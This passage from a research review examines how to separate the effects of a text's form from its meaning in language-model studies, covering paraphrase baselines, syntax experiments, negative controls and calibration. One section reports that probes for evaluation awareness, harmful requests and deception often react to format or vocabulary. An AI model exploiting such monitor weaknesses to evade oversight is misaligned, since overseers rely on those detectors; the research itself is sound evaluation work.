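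The procedure can also detect subtler effects. In 4,472 short biographies of professors and nurses, changing the person's gender from male to female lowered a model's odds of choosing "professor" by about 40%. But gender swaps changed the model's answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrases did, because the model was usually too confident for a shift of this size to change its answer.

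A paraphrase baseline can't simply be subtracted as the "form" part of an effect. In the medical exam questions, paraphrasing changed 95% as many answers as the gender swap in the smaller model and 81% as many in a larger one (6.0% against 7.4%, a significant difference). But the two edits may have changed different answers. If the gender swap moved every changed answer toward anxiety and the paraphrase moved them in all directions, the model would be biased even if both edits changed the same number of answers. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend a regression that measures direction when researchers already expect a particular one.

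Paraphrases may also alter the meaning. In a medical case, a slight change of emphasis can make a different diagnosis more plausible. Yang and colleagues point out that such changes would raise the baseline and make a real effect harder to detect, so a null result means only that an edit's effect was indistinguishable from that of paraphrasing. With 100 cases, the tests could also have missed modest effects.

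### The same parts of speech with different words

In a study presented at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2025, Shaib and colleagues did the opposite, keeping the grammatical pattern of a sentence and changing what it says. They further trained three OLMo-2 models on 21,606 statements linking pairs such as Paris and France. Each type of fact, such as a place's country or a work's genre, had its own sequence of parts of speech. All the statements had roughly the same bland meaning, that one thing is somehow associated with another.

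They then measured how often the models completed a pair correctly after changes to the sentence. The results for the model with 7 billion parameters were:

| Version of the sentence | Pattern for the same type of fact | Pattern for another type |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| Synonyms | 0.91 | 0.43 |
| Antonyms | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Random words, same parts of speech | 0.22 | 0.27 |
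| Paraphrase with a different structure | 0.75 | 0.63 |

Shaib and colleagues found that replacing words with their antonyms barely reduced accuracy, and they conclude that syntax can override meaning. But accuracy fell to 0.22 on the sentences with random words, which have the same sequence of parts of speech as those with antonyms, so the sequence alone can't explain both results. Antonyms such as "hot" and "cold" tend to appear in similar sentences, so a model may treat an antonym much like the word it replaced. If so, vocabulary matters at least as much as grammar.

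With random words, the right pattern gave no advantage. The smallest model scored 0.24 with the pattern for the same type of fact and 0.25 with the pattern for another type. The largest scored 0.13 and 0.24. Zewe writes in an MIT News article about the study that models often still answered correctly when the question was complete nonsense, but in this experiment they usually didn't.

The first row of the table is better evidence for an effect of form. The models lost between 45% and 57% of their accuracy when a fact was given the wording for another type of fact, although the meaning hardly changed. Form here includes the choice of words as well as the sentence pattern, because both differed between types. The researchers had also deliberately trained the models on data in which each type of fact had only one pattern, so the figure doesn't apply to ordinary models.

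They looked for the same effect in models they hadn't trained, using templates from FlanV2, a large collection of instructions. Because they didn't know which templates each model associated with a task, they counted a template as familiar if the model answered correctly with it and as unfamiliar if it didn't. They then replaced some of the words with synonyms. In a test of sentiment, GPT-4o scored 0.69 on the templates counted as familiar and 0.36 on those counted as unfamiliar.

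This gap could appear without any link between syntax and subject. If a template confuses a model for whatever reason, a version with a few synonyms will probably confuse it too. Shaib and colleagues call the GPT-4o results speculative because they don't know whether the model had seen these templates in training. Ratkovic's FLAN-T5 learned from the same family of data, so repeating the experiment on it would be more useful for judging his method.

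An older experiment shows that the grammar of earlier sentences can affect which later sentences a model prefers. *Language model acceptability judgements are not always robust to context* (Sinha, Gauthier and colleagues, 2022) tested GPT-2 and five OPT models on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, with other sentences in front. When the earlier sentences followed the grammatical rule being tested, the models preferred the grammatical member of the pair up to 20 percentage points more often. When the earlier sentences broke that rule, the largest model's accuracy fell by more than 70 points. Sentences that broke other rules lowered accuracy by up to 20 points, and unrelated passages from Wikipedia had almost no effect. Words shared between the earlier sentences and the test pair did not explain the results.

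A shuffled remark might likewise make a well-formed reply less probable, and so lower its score, just because the model has read something ungrammatical. This could happen even if the remark's word order contained no useful information. But the fall of 70 points required more than 700 tokens of ungrammatical text, so one short remark probably has a much smaller effect.

### Averaging out meaning inside a model

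Researchers can also separate form from meaning in a model's internal activity. Each layer of a model, or stage of processing, represents a sentence as one or more long lists of numbers, called vectors. Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2021), in *Disentangling Syntax and Semantics in the Brain with Deep Networks*, introduced a way to isolate the part of these vectors that reflects syntax. They generated many sentences with the same syntax but different words, and averaged GPT-2's vectors for them. Let g be the part that the sentences share and z the rest:

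vector for sentence i = g + zᵢ

average over k sentences = g + (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₖ) / k

If the z's average out to zero, the average approaches g as the number of sentences grows. The researchers used these averages to study the brain activity of 345 people listening to stories.

They also trained linear models to test whether meaning had disappeared from the averages. The models tried to predict three features they classed as semantic: a word's frequency, its embedding and its category of meaning. The models could predict all three from the full vectors but none from the averages. The models could still predict two syntactic features, parts of speech and the depth of the sentence's grammatical structure, from the averages.

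Ratkovic's nonsense-word control lacks this kind of evidence, but the evidence has limits. A linear test can miss information that a model stores nonlinearly. The averaging also relies on the assumption that sentences with the same syntax have nothing else in common. If a grammatical pattern suggests a meaning of its own, as construction grammarians argue, that meaning is part of g and remains after averaging.

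In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) applied the idea to meaning as well. They mainly studied DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, using about 2,000 pairs of short sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". To isolate meaning, they translated each sentence into six languages and averaged the vectors for the translations, which have the same content but differ in grammar and vocabulary.

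They then removed each average from the vector for the original English sentence. If X is the sentence's vector and S the average, the new vector is

X − (X·S / |S|²) S

This subtracts the part of X that points in the same direction as S. For example, if X is (3, 4) and S is (2, 0), the result is (0, 4).

They ran two tests to see what information remained in the new vectors. One tested whether a classifier could identify the sentence's sequence of parts of speech. The other tested whether an English paraphrase of the sentence was among the three closest matches.

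| What the researchers removed | Parts of speech identified | Paraphrase in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Average for the sentence's syntax | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Average for its meaning | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Average for a random other syntax | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Average for a random other meaning | 0.85 | 0.83 |

The last two rows are a check, because removing anything from a vector might damage it. Removing randomly chosen averages made little difference, so the large effects depend on matching the average to the sentence.

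The method removed syntax much more thoroughly than meaning. Even after a sentence's meaning average was removed from its vector, the three closest matches among about 2,000 sentences included the right paraphrase 66% of the time, compared with about 0.15% for three random choices. Each figure comes from the layer that gave the best result, so the losses may be larger in other layers. This vector would fail the exclusion restriction as a negative control for meaning, because it still carries information about meaning.

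Removing syntax made paraphrases slightly easier to find, perhaps because sentences with the same grammar no longer crowded them out. But on a second measure, based on which sentences lie closest to one another, removing syntax made paraphrases less similar, especially in the middle layers, while removing meaning had little effect on the similarity of sentences with the same syntax. Acevedo and colleagues conclude that the model represents syntax and meaning partly separately, and that syntax is easier to isolate from meaning than meaning is from syntax.

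The two averages also account for at most about 40% of each vector's squared length, even in the middle layers. The remainder could be information about particular words, or syntax and meaning that the averages missed. Acevedo and colleagues acknowledge that a sequence of parts of speech only approximates syntax. For example, "She opened the box with a knife" and "She opened the box with a lid" have the same sequence, but "with a knife" modifies "opened" and "with a lid" modifies "the box". The researchers inspected examples of every sequence and found that each sequence usually had only one structure in practice.

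### Detectors that respond to format

AI safety researchers face the same difficulty with probes, simple classifiers meant to detect something from a model's internal activity. Some probes are built to detect evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Test questions often have a recognizable format, such as multiple choice, so a probe may learn to detect the format instead.

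Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, varied the two separately. She trained one probe in the usual way, on standard test questions and casual requests from users. She trained another on all four combinations of purpose and format. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as tests:

| Prompts | Usual training | Training on all four combinations |
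|---|---|---|
| Test questions in test format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test prompts in casual format | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests in casual format | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests rewritten in test format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe depended almost entirely on format. Devbunova ruled out some other explanations by matching the lengths of its training prompts and by rewriting user requests in an academic tone, which had almost no effect. She also found that some of the rewritten requests accidentally included answers. Removing these raised the share that the probe classified as tests from 55–70% to about 94%, so the included answers had been hiding part of the effect.

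It is less certain that the other probe learned to recognize tests. Devbunova describes the "test prompts in casual format", which are opening lines from a collection of dialogues, as only an approximation. The probe also trained on examples from the same four sources that it later classified, so it could have learned to recognize each source. A user's request rewritten as a multiple-choice question does look like a test, and format is often good evidence of purpose, so a probe that uses format isn't necessarily wrong.

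*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) built its probe from 16 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair had the same style, length and topic, and differed only in wording that suggested either a test or ordinary use. This matching removes the difference in format, but a probe could still learn to react to words such as "benchmark".

Detectors of harmful requests have a similar weakness. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) trained probes that identified such requests almost perfectly. When the harmful content was replaced with something harmless but the grammar and length were kept, the probes still classified between 63% and 92% of the requests as harmful. After the harmless requests in two of the collections were paraphrased, the probes correctly classified between 83% and 100% of them as harmless. Vocabulary also affected the probes, which often classified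 innocent questions, such as how to "kill" a computer process, as harmful.

Probes for deception can also respond to the wrong features. *Position* (2026), a critique of research on misaligned AI, found that they often flagged false statements as deceptive when those statements weren't meant to deceive, such as sarcasm, role-play and translations of someone else's lie. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), the design of the system prompt, the general instructions that a model receives, explained 70.6% of the variation in performance among 2,000 deception probes. A detector's performance can therefore depend heavily on how the researcher words the instructions, although different instructions also differ in meaning, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of form alone.

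### How much was form, and who checked?

The studies measure different things, so their figures for form are only roughly comparable:

| Study | Figure for form | Main check on the control |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 7% to 29% of the variation in ratings | Read every rewrite |
| Yang and colleagues | Paraphrasing changed 81% to 95% as many answers as a gender swap | Measured the size of edits; ran positive and negative controls |
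| Shaib and colleagues | 45% to 57% of accuracy lost with another type's wording | Read and corrected the sentences |
| Devbunova | Format alone triggered the usual probe 96% as often as real tests did | Matched lengths; removed accidental answers |
| Wang and colleagues | 63% to 92% of harmless requests still flagged | Paraphrased the harmless requests |

Form has the most influence when it is closely tied to the right answer in the training data, as it is for the probes and for the models that Shaib and colleagues trained. It has less influence when a general-purpose model rates ordinary statements. Ratkovic's scoring model is closer to a general-purpose model rating statements, but the 7% to 29% range doesn't predict the result for his data, because agreement with a policy should depend mainly on the policy itself, whereas the probability of a reply also depends on its length, style and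 wording.

The checks differ more than the table suggests. Reading a rewrite can show that a person would understand it the same way as the original, and matching lengths can rule out one specific explanation. Only two groups measured how much of the unwanted property remained in their control. Caucheteux and colleagues detected no meaning with a linear test, while Acevedo and colleagues found that much of the unwanted property remained.

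## How can the design be repaired?

Researchers can repair several faults in Ratkovic's design simply by scoring more texts. They can't be certain that a control is free of meaning, or that they have found every hidden cause in a corpus. Some statistical methods do allow for imperfect controls, but each remedy has its own assumptions.

### New contexts and better-matched words

The model can write new contexts from each version of the remark, so that the generated contexts don't supply the original remark's meaning. In the train example, the comparison would then show the full 2.3-nat effect of the news instead of 0.3. But the contexts would no longer cancel out, which would make the comparison much noisier. Averaging over ten contexts for each version removes nine tenths of the added variance.

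A model asked to write a passage around "gone the has train last" may well write about a word puzzle, which could lower the reply's score for reasons unrelated to grammar. A simpler option in a study of conversations is to use the messages people sent before the remark. These are the same for every version of the remark, and nobody wrote them to summarize it. The comparison then measures what the remark added to what the speakers had already said.

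Swapping real words avoids the extra tokens and unfamiliarity of invented ones. The program in *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* swaps words only within a document and only when they share a detailed grammatical tag, such as "plural noun". The document keeps the same words, so their frequencies don't change, and singular subjects keep singular verbs. A single remark is too short for this, but a researcher could swap words among all the remarks in a corpus. If the swapped words also had similar frequencies and the same number of tokens, each control would have words about as common as the original's and would match it in length.

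The tags don't record everything about a word. "Praised" and "slept" are both past-tense verbs, so "The director praised the performance" could become "The doctor slept the window", which isn't grammatical. When swapping words produces a normal sentence with a different meaning, that sentence can be one of the versions in a more informative design.

### Crossing meaning with form

A two-by-two design changes meaning and form separately and together. Each reply gets four scores, one after each version of the remark. Suppose that researchers write four versions of many remarks, following the pattern below, and that the true replies have these average scores:

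| | Meaning kept | Meaning changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Form kept** | "The last train has gone": −20 | "The last cake has gone": −26 |
| **Form changed** | "There are no more trains tonight": −21 | "There are no more cakes tonight": −26.5 |

Changing the meaning lowers the average score by 6 nats in the original form and by 5.5 in the other form. The effect of meaning is the average of these, 5.75 nats. Changing the form lowers the score by 1 nat with the original meaning and by 0.5 with the other, so the effect of form is 0.75 nats. The interaction is 6 − 5.5 = 0.5 nats, which is how much more a change of meaning lowers the score in the original form than in the other.

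Without the fourth version, a researcher would attribute 6 nats to meaning and 1 to form. These add up to 7, but changing both together lowers the score by only 6.5.

The design also solves the problem of having the same reply on both sides of a regression. All four scores include the reply's own baseline, which cancels when we subtract one score from another. In the earlier model of a remark with no influence, where every control had a coefficient of about 0.32, the two-by-two design gives effects that average zero, with a standard error of 0.1 for 100 independent replies. The interaction has a standard error of 0.2, so measuring it as precisely takes four times as many replies.

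The size of each effect depends on how drastic the change is. A large effect of meaning is no surprise when the meanings are as different as cakes and trains and both forms are ordinary English. The measured effect of meaning also includes the effect of changing the vocabulary. In some sentences, swapping the nouns avoids this problem because it changes the meaning but keeps the same words. If "Call a vet" scores higher after "The man bit the dog" than after "The dog bit the man", the choice of words can't be the reason. The score might be higher because "dog" is closer to the reply, but the passive version, "The dog was bitten by the man", would test that.

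### Editing the meaning and checking the result

*Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) automates this kind of edit. A parser turns a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom. A rule then changes the graph, for example by swapping two participants, adding a negation or replacing a word with its opposite. A generator turns the new graph back into a sentence, and another model classifies that sentence as contradicting the original, following from it or doing neither. The main test used only sentences that this model classified as contradictions with more than 90% confidence.

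Two annotators each compared 200 of the new sentences with the originals and found that the meaning had changed in 98% to 100% of them. Depending on the annotator and the source of the sentences, 34% to 45% of the new sentences were less fluent than the original and 18% to 36% were more fluent. An awkward remark might lower the score of any reply, and a researcher could mistake that lower score for an effect of meaning. Passing the original through the parser and generator without changing the graph should give both versions similar defects.

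A contradiction makes a good control for a shared topic. "The last train hasn't gone" is still about the last train, but it removes the reason to call a taxi. However, the scoring model has to process "hasn't" correctly, and models sometimes handle negation poorly. Li and colleagues tested 29 sentence-embedding models. In 29% of the comparisons involving an added negation, the model scored the negated sentence as at least as similar to the original as a real paraphrase. If a scoring model has the same weakness, a small effect may only reflect its failure to process the negation.

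A version that changes only the form should imply the original sentence, and the original should imply it. "There are no more trains tonight" doesn't quite pass this test, because the last train may have left hours ago or never run. A strict check would reject many natural paraphrases, so researchers have to decide how much difference in meaning they will accept.

### Rewriting a text twice

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, developed a more general way to give both versions the same defects. They wanted to know which qualities of a text raise its rating from a reward model, which developers use to rate responses when training chatbots. They told GPT-4o to change only one quality of each text, but it also tended to correct typing errors.

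Their solution is to rewrite each text twice, first to change the quality and then to restore it. For a text that had the quality to begin with,

effect = rating of the text rewritten twice − rating of the text rewritten once

For a text that lacked the quality, the order of subtraction is reversed. Neither calculation uses the original rating, so correcting typing errors affects both sides equally.

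For example, one film review that began with a vowel and contained many typing errors had a rating of −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant and also corrected the errors, which raised the rating to −5.6. Rewriting it again to begin with a vowel left the rating at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that an initial vowel lowers the rating by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of zero. Reber and colleagues repeated this on many reviews, adding more and more errors to those that began with a vowel. The estimates from a single rewrite became increasingly biased, but those from double rewriting stayed near zero.

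The method is reliable if the rewriter's accidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and don't interact with the quality, meaning that they add the same amount to the rating whether or not the text has the quality.

In the two-by-two example, meaning and form interact. Suppose the rewriter always leaves a remark in the changed form. The effect of meaning in the original form is 6 nats, but a single rewrite gives −20 − (−26.5) = 6.5 and double rewriting gives −21 − (−26.5) = 5.5, so both are wrong by half a nat. Without the interaction, double rewriting would give the right answer, but a single rewrite would still include the effect of form.

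Double rewriting also works only if the second rewrite can restore what the first removed. A model can make a polite remark rude and then polite again, but it can't recover "The last train has gone" from a row of placeholders. The method is therefore useful for changing a property of a text, but not for deleting all its content.

### Controls that are only partly valid

Some leakage may remain even in a careful control, and a hidden cause may not affect the control and the original comparison equally. Rohde and Hazlett (2024), in *Causal progress with imperfect placebo treatments and outcomes*, let researchers state a plausible range for each problem. For a negative control outcome in a linear regression,

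effect = estimate − m × (control estimate − control's true effect)

Here m is the bias in the original comparison divided by the bias in the control. The usual correction assumes that m is 1 and that the control's true effect is 0.

In the study of crisis counseling, suppose that clients whose counselors use positive language end in a better mood than other clients by 0.40 points, but were already in a better mood by 0.15 points in their opening message. The true effect of positive language on this control is zero, because the opening message came first. If m is between 0.5 and 2, the effect of positive language on final mood is between 0.40 − 2 × 0.15 = 0.10 and 0.40 − 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.325. It would reach zero only if m were about 2.7, and researchers can debate whether a ratio that high is plausible.

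Similar algebra applies to controls made from altered text, except that we subtract the effect of form instead of a bias. In an earlier example, the intact remark raised the reply's score by 4.2 nats and the nonsense version raised it by 0.5. If meaning that survives in the nonsense version accounts for up to 0.2 of those 0.5 nats, form accounts for the remaining 0.3 to 0.5. If form also has between 0.8 and 1.5 times as much effect in the intact remark as in the nonsense version, meaning contributes between 4.2 − 1.5 × 0.5 = 3.45 nats and 4.2 − 0.8 × 0.3 = 3.96 nats.

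The shuffled version raised the score by 3.0 nats, so the assumptions matter much more. If the same words contribute 0.8 to 1.5 times as much in the intact remark as in the shuffled one, word order could contribute anywhere from −0.3 to 1.8 nats.

Rohde and Hazlett tried their method on observational data about a job training program whose effect was also known from an experiment. Under assumptions they considered reasonable, the range of estimates included the experimental result. They acknowledge that the range will be uninformative if researchers know little about how the control might fail.

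### Several controls, some of them invalid

A researcher with several candidate controls may believe that some are valid without knowing which. Yu, Shi and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2025), in *Fortified Proximal Causal Inference with Many Invalid Proxies*, show how to estimate an effect if at least γ of K candidate negative control exposures are valid. The valid exposures needn't be a majority, but the method also requires a valid negative control outcome. Researchers can repeat the analysis with different values of γ. The estimates should agree, apart from chance, as long as γ is no higher than the true number of valid exposures.

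Ratkovic's three controls can't be the candidates, because they contain no information about a hidden cause that the original remark lacks. A message that the same speaker sent to somebody else would be a better candidate, because it may reflect the speaker's character but can't have influenced a person who never read it.

The method in *Leveraging specificity for causal inference in observational studies* (Miao, 2025) doesn't require researchers to name any negative control, but the study must have several exposures and several outcomes. In the simplest case, one hidden cause affects all of them linearly. In a table with exposures as rows and outcomes as columns, confounding alone then makes each row of associations a multiple of every other row. The rows might be (1, 2, 4), (2, 4, 8) and (3, 6, 12). A real effect of the second exposure on the second outcome would change the 4 in the second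 row to, say, 7.

This works only if real effects are fairly rare, because otherwise there is no clear pattern for them to depart from. Miao's test needs loose upper limits on how many exposures can affect an outcome and how many outcomes an exposure can affect. To estimate the effects, he requires that each exposure affect at most half of the outcomes, and that the causes of any two outcomes together make up at most half of the exposures.

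In a corpus, the exposures could be features of a remark and the outcomes features of the reply. But one such exposure, rudeness, may affect almost everything about a reply. Miao discusses a similar problem with smoking, which causes many diseases. He suggests measuring the chemicals in tobacco smoke separately, because each has more specific effects. Researchers could likewise divide rudeness into insults, interruptions and commands, though each of these might still have many effects.

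### Calibration against a set of controls

Many negative controls together can show how wrong a method usually is. Schuemie, in *Method Validity*, a chapter of a handbook for research on medical records, describes how to use them to correct a significance test. The analyst estimates the mean bias μ and its spread σ from the controls, after allowing for sampling error, and then calculates

z = (estimate − μ) / √(σ² + standard error²)

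Suppose that 20 controls have a mean bias of 0.15 and a spread of 0.10, and that the estimate of interest is 0.40 with a standard error of 0.08. The ordinary z is 0.40 / 0.08 = 5.0, far above the usual threshold of 1.96. The calibrated z is (0.40 − 0.15) / √(0.10² + 0.08²), or about 1.95, just below the threshold.

Subtracting the mean bias lowers z only to 3.1. The rest of the fall comes from the spread of the biases, because nobody knows whether the bias in this estimate is typical. Collecting more data wouldn't help much, since z would be only 2.5 even with a standard error of zero.

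Schuemie recommends 50 to 100 controls. With only 20, the mean bias is uncertain by at least 0.10 / √20, or about 0.02, which lowers z slightly further, to about 1.92.

Calibration assumes that the bias in the estimate of interest comes from the same distribution as the biases in the controls. Some epidemiologists want each control to have the same confounding as the original comparison. Schuemie considers this unrealistic because nobody knows the full structure of the confounding. He prefers a large set of controls that covers many kinds of bias.

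Each control must still have some potential for bias. Schuemie's example of a useless control is the last digit of a social security number, which is practically random. Ratkovic's facts about capital cities have a similar weakness. They share no topic with the film remarks, so they can't reveal a bias due to a shared topic. In the card puzzle data, replies from other groups would be better controls, because those groups were solving the same kind of puzzle but never saw the remark. But these replies wouldn't reveal a bias due to the relationship between two particular speakers.

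### How much of the control to subtract

When a study pairs each comparison with its own control, researchers often subtract the control's estimate in full, which can be a mistake. *Slamming the sham* (Gelman and Vákár, 2019) reanalyzes 38 experiments on whether magnetic fields of different frequencies affect the flow of calcium in chick brains. The original researchers had repeated each experiment with the field switched off and subtracted the second result from the first. The results with the field off differed from zero by no more than chance would explain, so subtracting them removed no detectable bias and roughly doubled the variance. It also made some frequencies appear to work and others not, and the researchers speculated about why. Without the subtraction, the estimated effects were all positive.

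Gelman and Vákár use a multilevel model, which estimates from all the pairs together how much the biases vary. If the controls show that the biases have mean μ and spread σ, and one control has an estimate c with standard error s, the estimated bias for that pair is approximately

bias = μ + w × (c − μ), where w = σ² / (σ² + s²)

This approximation treats any effect size as equally plausible in advance. In the calibration example, μ is 0.15 and σ is 0.10. Suppose the effect estimated at 0.40 also has its own control, which gives an estimate of 0.30 with a standard error of 0.08. Then w is 0.61, the estimated bias is 0.24 and the corrected effect is 0.16. Subtracting the control in full would give 0.10. If σ were only 0.01, w would be about 0.02, so this control would have almost no effect on the estimated bias, which would stay close to the mean bias μ.

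In August 2026, Gelman's blog discussed a proposal by Miha Gazvoda to use this model for placebo tests in general. The post, *Placebo tests deserve a model, not just a glance*, points out that biomedical researchers usually subtract the placebo result even if it is mostly noise, while economists often ignore it if it isn't significant. Gelman recommends a partial adjustment. With only one comparison and one control, the size of the adjustment has to come from prior knowledge, and he admits he has no good example of this. A study of thousands of remarks and replies should have enough repetition to estimate that size from the data.

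A reader's comment on the post points out that once researchers use a placebo test to correct their estimate, it no longer tests the design, and the correction itself needs testing. One answer is to calibrate with half of the controls and test the correction on the other half.

The same comment suggests deciding in advance how large a bias would matter, then checking whether the confidence interval rules out a bias that large. If the limit is 0.5 nats in either direction, a control with an interval from −0.1 to 0.3 passes, but one with an interval from −0.4 to 0.9 doesn't, even though that interval includes zero.

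### Adjusting for other features of a text

The methods described so far need a control text or a control outcome. Imai and Nakamura (2026), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, instead use a language model's internal activity to adjust for the other features of a text. Their main example is whether voters prefer political candidates with military experience. Biographies that mention military service may also differ from others in length and in details about education and family.

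The method has four steps:

1. A language model writes each biography, or repeats an existing one word for word, and the researchers record its internal representation. They recommend using the numbers for the last token, of which Llama 3 8B has 4,096.
2. Survey respondents rate biographies that the researchers assign to them at random.
3. A neural network learns to predict the ratings from military experience and a short summary of the representation. Imai and Nakamura call this summary a deconfounder.
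4. The researchers use the summary to estimate each biography's probability of mentioning military experience, and combine this with the predicted ratings to estimate the effect.

The order of the last two steps matters because the full representation would always give a probability of 0 or 1, which is the overlap problem that Tierney and colleagues encountered, but the summary only has to contain whatever else affects the ratings. In simulations with 4,000 generated biographies, the method was less biased than earlier methods that learn their own representations of the texts. In the real experiment, military experience significantly affected the ratings.

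The main assumption is separability, which means one can change the feature of interest without changing the other features that affect the outcome. This is plausible for a sentence about military service but much less so for the whole meaning of a remark, since the words would have to stay the same. Estimated probabilities close to 0 or 1 are a warning sign that the assumption may not hold. Imai and Nakamura also suggest editing only the feature of interest, collecting new ratings and checking whether the estimated effect stays about the same.

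A companion paper, *Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence for Causal Inference with Unstructured Data* (2025), applies the approach to texts that act as confounders. In a corpus of dialogue, an analyst could summarize the model's representation of the earlier messages and use the summary to adjust for their topic and mood. This adjustment can't account for a hidden cause that isn't reflected in those messages.

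### Two text-based proxies for a hidden cause

When earlier texts contain only uncertain clues to a hidden cause, *Proximal Causal Inference With Text Data* (Chen, Bhattacharya and Keith, 2024) uses two such texts, both written before the exposure. One language model predicts the hidden cause from the first text, and a different model predicts it from the second, both without training examples for the task. The two predictions then serve as the negative control exposure and the negative control outcome in a general version of the two-control method.

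Using separate texts matters because a misleading phrase in a shared text could fool both models. Their guesses would then share errors as well as the hidden cause. Chen and colleagues prove that their arrangement satisfies the method's conditions and that several seemingly reasonable alternatives don't.

They also propose checking the odds ratio between the two guesses among cases with the same recorded characteristics. An odds ratio near 1 means that the guesses are almost unrelated, so at least one of them is probably a poor indicator of the hidden cause. A very high ratio suggests that they share errors. The threshold for "very high" depends on the models' accuracy. If the hidden cause is present in half of the cases and the models' errors are independent, the odds ratio is about 4.5 when each model is right 80% of the time and about 21 when each is right 90% of the time.

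Chen and colleagues tested the check on synthetic data and on simulations that used real clinical notes. It correctly flagged violations of the conditions. The estimated effects had little bias when the guesses passed the check, but were often biased when the guesses failed.

In a corpus of dialogue, the two texts could be earlier messages. But the messages in a conversation are replies to one another, so two of them may be related for reasons other than the hidden cause. Messages from two separate conversations would be safer, but only if the hidden cause is a lasting trait, such as a speaker's disposition, rather than the topic of this conversation.

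### A short protocol

A study of whether a reply depends on the meaning of the previous remark could combine these remedies as follows:

1. Name the rival explanation. Eggers and colleagues define a placebo test by the particular departure from the design's assumptions that it can detect, such as a shared topic.
2. Write the four versions of each remark. Match their token counts and word frequencies as closely as possible, check the meanings with an entailment model and read a sample.
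3. Score only the reply, in its natural place after the real earlier messages. Analyze differences between scores instead of regressing one score on another.
4. Include a positive control for meaning. "So Anna is the taller one" should score higher after "Anna is taller than Ben" than after "Ben is taller than Anna".
5. Include a positive control for form. "I like tea" and "I am fond of tea" mean almost the same thing, but "So am I" fits only the second.
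6. Build at least 50 negative controls with replies from other conversations on the same topic. Use half to calibrate the estimates and the other half to test the calibration.
7. If the claim is about how people influence each other, find proxies for hidden causes outside the remark. The two-by-two design alone supports claims only about the scoring model.
8. State a failure criterion before scoring anything. For example, the design fails if either positive control shows an effect of less than 1 nat, or if the confidence interval for the average remaining bias extends beyond 0.5 nats in either direction.
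9. Report the effect of meaning, the effect of form and the interaction, with standard errors that allow for replies from the same conversation. If the design fails, publish the failure and make no claim about form or meaning.
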